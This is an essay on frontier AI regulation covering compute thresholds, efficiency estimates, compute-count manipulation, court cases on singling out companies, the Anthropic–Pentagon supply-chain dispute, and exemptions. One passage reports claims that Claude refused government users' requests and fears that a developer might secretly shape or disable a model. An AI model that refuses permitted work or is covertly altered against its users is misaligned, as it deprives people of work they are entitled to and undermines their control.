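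*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, put many capability tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and less than 3 × 10^24 a year after that. An older estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold. It left out post-training, the stage in which developers teach a base model to reason, write code and follow instructions.

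*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research nonprofit MIRI, gives a much higher figure. It identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute up to that point, and estimates that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for poor efficiency with huge amounts of compute. The commenter expected the figure to be close to earlier estimates without those two models.

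| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute that matches a 10^26 model after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The commenter's objection is a good one for judging how fast the best engineers are improving, but it matters less for a legal threshold. A compute threshold covers wasteful models like Castellan's, then misses the more efficient ones that match them a few months later. The speed at which efficient models catch up is therefore closer to the relevant number, though 60-fold is probably too high as a general rate.

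Even the lowest rate would be a problem for a law that keeps the same threshold for several years, and it already was one in 2024 and 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below 10^26. Models of this kind also perform better with more time to think about a question, and that computation doesn't count as training. In a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its leading models at the time, was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

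On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many had used "considerably less" and notes a clarification on X that the totals include post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but most of the models it sells would fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

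Competitors are also close behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model trailed the best publicly available closed ones by about three months in early December 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. At sixfold yearly gains, a developer six months behind could match a 10^26 model with about 4 × 10^25 operations, so Oriel is a realistic case.

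### Which way should the line move?

A fixed compute threshold can become too high for one purpose and too low for another. If the purpose is to cover any model that could help someone kill thousands of people, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves, because smaller training runs will produce such models. But a threshold meant to single out the newest and least understood models should rise as the leading developers train larger ones, or it will come to cover last year's ordinary models too. California's legislature seems to have wanted something of both, since it feared catastrophes but hoped to spare smaller companies.

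This explains much of the argument between David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, and his opponents. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his 17 October post about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which set the line at 10^25 FLOPs. He thought some of its ideas reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the line is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, and Sacks argued on 30 November that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms.

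Anthropic's published reply did not really address the reach of the compute line. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, responded to four other criticisms (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He did say that the draft translated the company's earlier proposals into legislative language, and those proposals contain a partial answer to Sacks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

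On those terms, Sacks is wrong about start-ups. Pennick would be exempt, and so would almost any company that investors still call a start-up. Castellan would be exempt too, because grocery sales are not revenue from AI. The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which has no financial test.

His argument about the word "eventually" is stronger. At the prices assumed above, a 10^25 training run costs about $14 million, and the cost will keep falling. Before long the compute condition will exclude hardly any large software company that trains its own models, so the revenue condition will almost entirely decide which of them are covered. Many established firms may by then earn $500 million a year from AI without building anything close to the frontier.

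The comparison with leading models is weaker. Four days after Sacks repeated his objection, Kaplan disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier were below 10^26, which means they were less than ten times above Anthropic's proposed line, if they exceeded it at all. A line at 10^26 would have spared Pennick, but it would also have missed those models.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal draft, also adds a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer, which in California depends on compute alone. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it gave the usual reason for exempting smaller companies, that they are less likely to develop powerful models. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but Oriel and the fast followers make it less reliable every year.

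### Staying under the line

A threshold can also change the behavior of the companies near it. The best evidence comes from France, where many labor regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found bunching, a bulge of firms just below 50 employees followed by a sharp drop. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor.

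Later work by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues suggests that much of the bulge came from firms under-reporting their staff. This matters here because regulators also depend on AI companies to report their own compute.

There is little reason to think developers are bunching below 10^26, though they could easily do so by stopping a training run early. Bunching would produce a cluster of models just under the line, whereas Anthropic said many of its models were well below it. The incentive is also weak, because the documents and reports SB 53 requires cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million. A stricter law, such as one that required official approval before release, would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

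Developers would also have more chances to manipulate the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that any compute rule has to answer. Does the total include the compute used to generate artificial training data? Does it include a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or an experimental technique that doesn't work? If a model keeps learning after release, does all of its later use count as training?

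Whether a law applies can depend on which computation counts toward its threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, 1.5 × 10^25 for post-training, 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 10^25 on a failed run. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. Without the synthetic data and the failed run, it is 8.5 × 10^25. A recital to the EU's AI Act says that synthetic data should count, and California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If states differ on what else counts, the same model could be a frontier model in New York but not in California, even though both laws use the same number.

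The compute count leaves out some methods almost entirely. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. If the larger model belongs to another company, the compute used to train it is unlikely to count toward the small model's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar problem with automated research. A covered model might discover a better design, which its developer might then use to build a stronger model with far less compute. They ask whether the new model should be covered because a covered model helped design it, and don't think there is an obvious answer.

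### Keeping the line current

A legislature can require scheduled reviews of the threshold. California's yearly review can only produce recommendations, which the legislature must pass. ARI would have a regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it directly. Anthropic's framework calls for a review at least once a year, with comments from companies, academics and the public. Given the efficiency estimates above, a review every three years would be far too slow. At sixfold yearly gains, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 216 between reviews.

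The EU went further by letting the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under the Act, the Commission must take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. An agency can act much faster than a parliament. But it can also move the threshold to include or exclude a particular company, and too many changes would make it hard for developers to plan training runs that take months.

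LawAI recommends that legislators write down the purpose of a definition, choose a body with enough expertise to update it, and give that body the information it needs. With a stated purpose, the agency can tell whether the threshold should rise or fall, and a court can measure the agency's decision against that purpose. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that more efficient training may leave compute thresholds with little connection to what regulators were trying to achieve. Without a stated purpose, it would be hard to tell when that had happened.

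The bill that Anthropic circulated was criticized as similarly rigid. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. A compute threshold that only Congress could change would have the same weakness and would go out of date faster.

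The more ambitious solution is to define frontier models by what they can do. ARI and Anthropic expect to need such a definition eventually, and ARI would have its regulator adopt one with help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A capability definition would cover Halden and Oriel and leave out Castellan's old model if that proved as mediocre as it looked. Finding a measure that companies and officials can agree on is difficult.

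One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that made o1 so much better than its size suggested, so a legal threshold based on loss alone would probably miss the same kind of model that a compute threshold misses.

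Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different worry about capability definitions. If a dangerous ability triggers regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers to find out what their models can do. This concern is serious if testing is voluntary, but less so if a low compute or spending line decides who must run the tests and the results decide who carries the heavier duties. A developer above the line could not avoid regulation by staying ignorant, and Pennick would have to run some tests but probably do little else. The line would still need regular updating, because a company below it would not have to test anything.

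## Courts and measures that single out companies

If a retailer like Castellan sued California over SB 53's compute threshold, it would almost certainly lose. Courts in the United States and Europe interfere little when lawmakers sort companies into classes. They examine a measure more closely when an agency puts one company into a class, or when officials seem to be punishing a critic. A measure can therefore be lawful and still fail the tests of generality or congruence.

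### Lines between classes of companies

American courts judge most distinctions in economic regulation by rational-basis review, an undemanding test under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court applied it to cable television in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Federal law required a local franchise for some systems that linked separately owned apartment buildings, but exempted identical systems if the buildings had a common owner. The Court upheld the distinction, holding that a challenger must rule out every conceivable reason for it, whether or not the legislature had that reason in mind, and that "rational speculation" without evidence is enough to justify it. One reason the Court accepted was that commonly owned systems would usually be small, so regulating them might cost more than it was worth.

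California's legislature gave almost the same reason for sparing small AI companies, so SB 53's thresholds would pass easily. Castellan could prove that its model was mediocre and still lose, because the test allows imprecise thresholds. As training gets more efficient, a court could also keep upholding a threshold that no longer tracked danger. Gowder's test would protect Castellan better, since lawmakers would need a reason they could offer the company itself, which might reasonably want some evidence that its model was dangerous.

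The EU's principle of equal treatment is more demanding on paper. Lawmakers must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have an objective justification. Two online retailers invoked it to challenge the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

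Zalando, a German fashion company, sells its own goods and hosts other merchants on its site. It argued that only about 30 million of its 83 million users counted, because the rest had not dealt with the other merchants. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that Zalando could not show which users had seen those merchants' listings, so the Commission could count them all. The court also rejected Zalando's equal-treatment claim, reasoning that marketplaces can spread dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population.

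Amazon challenged the user threshold, arguing that online shops do not pose the risks that social networks do. On 19 November 2025 the General Court held that the legislature had wide discretion and that the threshold was neither arbitrary nor manifestly unsuited to the law's aims, because platforms of that size can expose many people to illegal content.

The same reasoning would probably protect the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act is also easier to defend because it lets providers rebut its presumption, while the Digital Services Act does not let platforms above its threshold do the same. Zalando's defeat also matters for disputes over what counts as training compute, because a developer that cannot separate out the computation it wants to exclude may find that officials can count all of it.

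### When an agency picks the company

Many laws set criteria and leave an agency to decide who meets them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators, designate financial companies whose distress could threaten the economy. In December 2014 the Council designated the insurer MetLife, bringing it under Federal Reserve supervision.

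Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation in March 2016. The council's published guidance had committed it to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it had assumed MetLife's distress and asked what would follow. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. Collyer found both failures arbitrary and capricious, which is the test American courts use to review agency decisions. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

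MetLife won because the council had not followed its own rules, which is close to what Fuller meant by a lack of congruence. It did not have to prove that Congress had drawn a bad line or that a rival insurer was just as risky. Administrative law therefore protects congruence much better than equal protection law protects generality. An AI developer would usually have a better chance of contesting its own designation than of contesting the threshold.

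### When the target is a single company

Americans can also claim that officials have treated them as a "class of one". In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a person can sue if officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis. Grace Olech had asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a right over a strip of her land, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. Olech believed that officials resented an earlier lawsuit. The Court let her case go ahead.

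The "class of one" claim recognized in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) comes close to the philosophers' principle of treating like cases alike, but frontier developers would find it hard to use. Olech could compare herself with neighbors who had ordinary water connections, whereas an AI company has perhaps half a dozen rivals, each with differences the government could cite. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court also barred class-of-one claims by public employees, because employers must make subjective decisions about individuals. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to government contractors.

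The ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without trial, applies to legislatures. In 1974 Congress passed a law that named former President Richard Nixon and ordered federal officials to take custody of his papers and tapes. His agreement with the government would have allowed the tapes to be destroyed. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court called him "a legitimate class of one" because his were the only presidential materials that needed urgent protection. To decide whether the law was a punishment, the Court considered whether it imposed a kind of burden historically treated as punishment, whether it served some other purpose, and whether Congress had meant to punish.

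Under that test, a statute that applied only to Northgate could survive if Congress had a real safety reason and left out insulting language, but it would still fail Hayek's test of generality. Appeals courts have generally assumed that the Bill of Attainder Clause protects companies, though the Supreme Court has never decided the point. The clause does not protect a company from being singled out by an order from a president or cabinet secretary.

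*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that banned American app stores and hosting firms from supporting certain apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The law named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and set a general rule for adding others. Under that rule, the president had to give public notice and report to Congress first, steps the law did not require for TikTok.

In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law singling out TikTok served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it thought that Chinese control of the platform, together with its data on 170 million American users, justified special treatment. It also said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

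TikTok clearly resembled the companies covered by the law's general rule, so the law was less arbitrary than one that names a company without setting any criteria. Its enforcement was much harder to defend. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and the next day President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. The statute allowed one extension of at most 90 days, but he kept extending the pause for about a year, until ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture. The law had passed every constitutional test, but it failed the test of congruence almost immediately because the government did not enforce it as written.

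### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over a contract. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that the law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

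At this stage the department was applying the same rule to all suppliers. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use. The reason was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. A company that disagreed could sell to someone else.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling industry to meet defense needs, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal determinations followed on 3 March under two procurement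 statutes, with a supporting memo dated 2 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He added that the company had sought a role in approving operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might also secretly shape a model's behavior before delivery.

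Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked all the measures on 26 March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the parallel exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in wartime procurement (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

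| Question | Northern District of California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
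| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
| Result | Designation and most of the wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

The different definitions explain part of the split. Anthropic is plainly a "person" but would be a very unusual "adversary", since the department had given it top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to require no ill intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about deception. ABC News' *Federal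 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The courts' accounts of motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, after the same quarrel, and it would be odd if one punished Anthropic's speech and the other only its negotiating position. Lin relied on the officials' words, including the memo's complaints about the press and Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of arrogance. She also thought the government had conceded that accepting its terms on 27 February would not have protected the company, because officials would still have feared secret changes to the model. If so, Anthropic's refusal of the contract term can't fully explain the determinations.

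Other government conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was indispensable. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was starting to deploy Mythos.

The government has a better case on reliability than on sabotage. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, which addresses the fear of interference in the middle of an operation. But a supplier can train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks, and a commander has good reason to avoid a model that may refuse an order. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government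 users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a current military operation.

The record weakens both examples. The only refusals the Northern District of California describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The military dispute came from an executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. These facts make the risk look small, though a court might still let the department decide how much risk is acceptable.

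### Judging the measures against Anthropic

The Pentagon could have refused to buy Claude without violating the law or the principle of generality. Even Judge Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers, and MeriTalk notes that her ruling doesn't require it to use Anthropic's products.

Hegseth's ban on contractors fails both tests. Neither the contract clause nor the risk that a model will refuse instructions justifies barring a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Lin found that the statute did not give Hegseth the power to impose the ban. Trump's order to every agency has a similar problem, because it covers agencies with no military role, such as the housing regulator and the Treasury. Lin ruled against eight of those agencies, though she rejected the separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority.

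The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld passes the legal test for now but does less well on the principle. It is an order under a general statute, with criteria that Anthropic could contest, as Raz would require. But the court's broad definition makes those criteria a much weaker limit. According to CCIA, Henderson warned that any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable would count as a risk. Many software companies license their products on terms that customers dislike, and a rule that covers so many companies, like Fuller's gambling law, depends on officials to choose whom to pursue.

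The government's description of the danger also does not distinguish Anthropic from other developers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, said in May, "This is a fundamental black box." Every large language model is a black box, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. The relevant difference is that Anthropic refused the clause, which justifies not contracting with it but is a weak reason for a finding that associates the company with saboteurs.

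Anthropic brought neither a class-of-one claim nor an attainder claim, and neither would have been promising, since it was a contractor and the measures came from the executive. Its free-speech claim was more useful because it made the officials' motive relevant. A measure taken out of spite can still pass Gowder's test, but in a retaliation case officials must show that they would have done the same thing without the spite, so the law can be stricter here than the philosophy.

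Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's judgment protects the rest of Anthropic's business.

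### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, with both lawsuits pending, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), which credits Anthropic's work with the government. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) adds that the department never explained the controls.

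Officials could reasonably want the export controls to keep foreign hackers from using AI to find software vulnerabilities, an ability of the earlier Mythos model that had drawn the government's attention in April. Under rational-basis review, a reason that a judge can imagine is enough. A company also can't usually challenge export decisions as MetLife challenged its designation, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of them from that kind of review. Constitutional claims remain possible, but the controls lasted only 18 days, about as long as Anthropic had waited for its first injunction in March.

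The controls do much worse on publicity and generality. If the danger was hacking ability, the same controls should have applied to any rival's model with the same ability, and a published criterion would have let outsiders check whether they did. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce was responding to the models or to Anthropic, which was suing another department at the time. Other developers also could not learn what would lead to similar controls on their models, or what Anthropic did to get its own controls lifted.

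The Commerce Department has handled a similar case better. In August 2022 it told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Six weeks later the department published a rule covering all chips above stated performance levels. Urgency may justify starting with one company, since drafting a general rule takes time and a dangerous product can spread in days. That defence weakens the longer a general rule is delayed, and it requires at least a short public statement of the danger.

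## Exemptions for small firms, open models, research and the state

Governments also treat companies differently by exempting some of them from rules, usually by class. Most frontier AI laws have several exemptions for certain actors or activities, and these get less attention than the compute thresholds.

### Carve-outs and thresholds

A threshold limits a law to the cases that worry lawmakers. SB 53 leaves out a model trained with 10^24 operations because the legislature thought such a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An exemption leaves out a case that does have the worrying feature, for some other reason. For example, the EU's AI Act does not apply to an air force's targeting system, even though such a system can cause harm.

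Drafters can turn a threshold into a carve-out by rewording it, so a clause's position in a statute is weak evidence of which it is. SB 53's revenue line works as a carve-out, though it looks like a threshold, because it spares smaller firms even when their models are as dangerous as a large firm's. It therefore needs to be defended as a carve-out.

Calling a provision an exemption can affect how courts read it. EU judges generally read exceptions to a rule narrowly, so doubtful cases tend to fall under the rule. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), a dispute over overtime pay at a car dealership, the US Supreme Court rejected the practice of reading exemptions narrowly and called for a "fair reading" instead.

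### Small firms

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for most companies at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. A medium-sized firm with €40 million in turnover risks at most €2.8 million for a banned practice, instead of €35 million. Small firms may also file simpler technical documents and run a quality management system suited to their size.

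The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, extended the relief for these firms to "small mid-caps". ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) dates the regulation to 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* defines small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that all three EU institutions supported the extension and that the final text sets separate penalty caps for each category.

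According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated aim was to support these firms' growth. Trade groups had also pressed for relief. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that ACT's members found the Act's duties for high-risk systems disproportionate for small companies.

Little of this affects frontier models. The simpler paperwork is for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 101 caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for firms of every size. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate, but Pennick, the invented start-up just above 10^25 operations, could in principle owe most of a year's revenue.

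California did the reverse in SB 53, which spares smaller frontier developers. A committee of the California Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. OpenAI made the same argument in a letter to Governor Newsom that summer: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

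C. Steven Bradford, an American law professor, set out the economic argument for exempting small firms in "Does Size Matter?" (2004). Some compliance costs hardly vary with a firm's size, so small firms pay more per unit sold. Exempting the smallest firms makes sense if the cost to society of regulating them exceeds the benefit. Suppose a safety framework costs any developer $3 million a year. At a leading lab, it might cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, saving an expected $10 million. At a start-up with a weak model, the cut might be a tenth as large, so the rule would cost $3 million to save an expected $1 million.

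Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued the opposite in "Small Is Not Beautiful" (1998). He thought small firms often do more harm per unit they produce, for instance through workplace injuries and pollution. If so, an exemption protects the conduct the rule was meant to stop and shifts business toward the more harmful firms.

Both arguments depend on how harm grows with a firm's size. A restaurant can poison only the people who eat there, so a small one is usually less dangerous. A model's danger depends much more on its abilities than on its developer's sales. If the start-up's model were as capable as the leading lab's, the framework would again save $10 million, and Bradford's reasoning would support regulating it.

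Tarn, a hypothetical but plausible lab, has 80 employees, no sales, $3 billion from venture investors and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the EU it would count as a small firm if no large company held a quarter or more of its shares, but it would still have to meet the systemic-risk duties for its model. In California it would not have to publish a safety framework, and it would face no civil penalty for hiding an incident.

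### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are available for anyone to download and run. Providers of free and open-source general-purpose models are exempt from two of the four basic duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. They do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

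According to the recitals, open models are already fairly transparent because so much about them is published, and they help research and economic growth. Weights reveal little about the training data, however, so the duty concerning that data still applies. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so Oriel, the invented Asian lab with a downloadable model of 4 × 10^25 operations, would owe the full set of duties. The exemption mainly benefits smaller open projects. Companies that build on their models lose most, because the weights don't show how a provider tested them.

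The US federal review of new models has a much broader exclusion. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, whose sources had been briefed on the framework. They added that the framework is not to be read as restricting open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the text, so no official reason for the exclusion is available. A likely reason is in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where the administration praised open models as useful to start-ups and as possible global standards.

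As long as open models trail the leaders by some months, the state-of-the-art condition would leave most of them out anyway. The exclusion matters only when an open model catches up, and a review would then be more useful than usual, because a developer cannot take back weights that thousands of people have copied. A defender could answer that American officials have no say over foreign open models, so a review would only slow down American ones. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't address the risk from hackers, who can use American or foreign models.

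SB 53 has no exemption for open models. The law excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend dangerous answers by showing that a rival's free model gives them too.

### Research and universities

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two research exclusions. The first covers systems and models built solely for scientific research and development. The second covers any research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The second exclusion applies to companies as well as university laboratories, although the recitals justify the exclusions by reference to innovation and the freedom of science. Developers that keep their strongest models in-house for months probably benefit most. Article 55 limits this benefit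 by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development as well as use. A model that a company uses only internally may still fall outside this requirement, because it may never count as placed on the market.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, included a more careful research exemption in its 2024 Framework Convention on AI. The treaty exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

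American legislators have been less consistent. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited universities engaged in academic research. SB 53 does not mention universities, and one with over $500 million in revenue (Stanford has many times that) would become a large frontier developer with its first training run above 10^26 operations. The question is not yet urgent, because such a run would cost something like $140 million.

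### Models already on the market

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, while providers of newer models had to comply at once. xAI therefore got two years for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, but OpenAI got no transition period for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August. The recitals justify such transitions by legal certainty and the need for time to adapt. Fuller's principle that rules should govern future conduct also supports them, since a provider may have no records of data it collected years earlier.

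The grace period benefits companies that were already selling models in 2025, and new entrants did not get one. The risk the rules don't cover shrinks as developers retire old models, but it lasts longer for open-weight models, which people can keep using indefinitely. The grace period is also easier to justify for some duties than for others. A provider may be unable to reconstruct its training data, but it can test an old model for dangerous abilities as easily as a new one.

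SB 53 implicitly exempts models released before 2026 from transparency reports, because developers must publish one only when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

### Military, national security and government use

The AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion applies to the work of private contractors as well as armies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act still applies to a system that police also use to investigate ordinary crime, and a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if a defense ministry also buys it.

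The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defense and does not require states to apply it to national security activities, though these must still respect international law, including human rights law. States may apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks by other measures, which leaves the treatment of frontier developers largely to each government.

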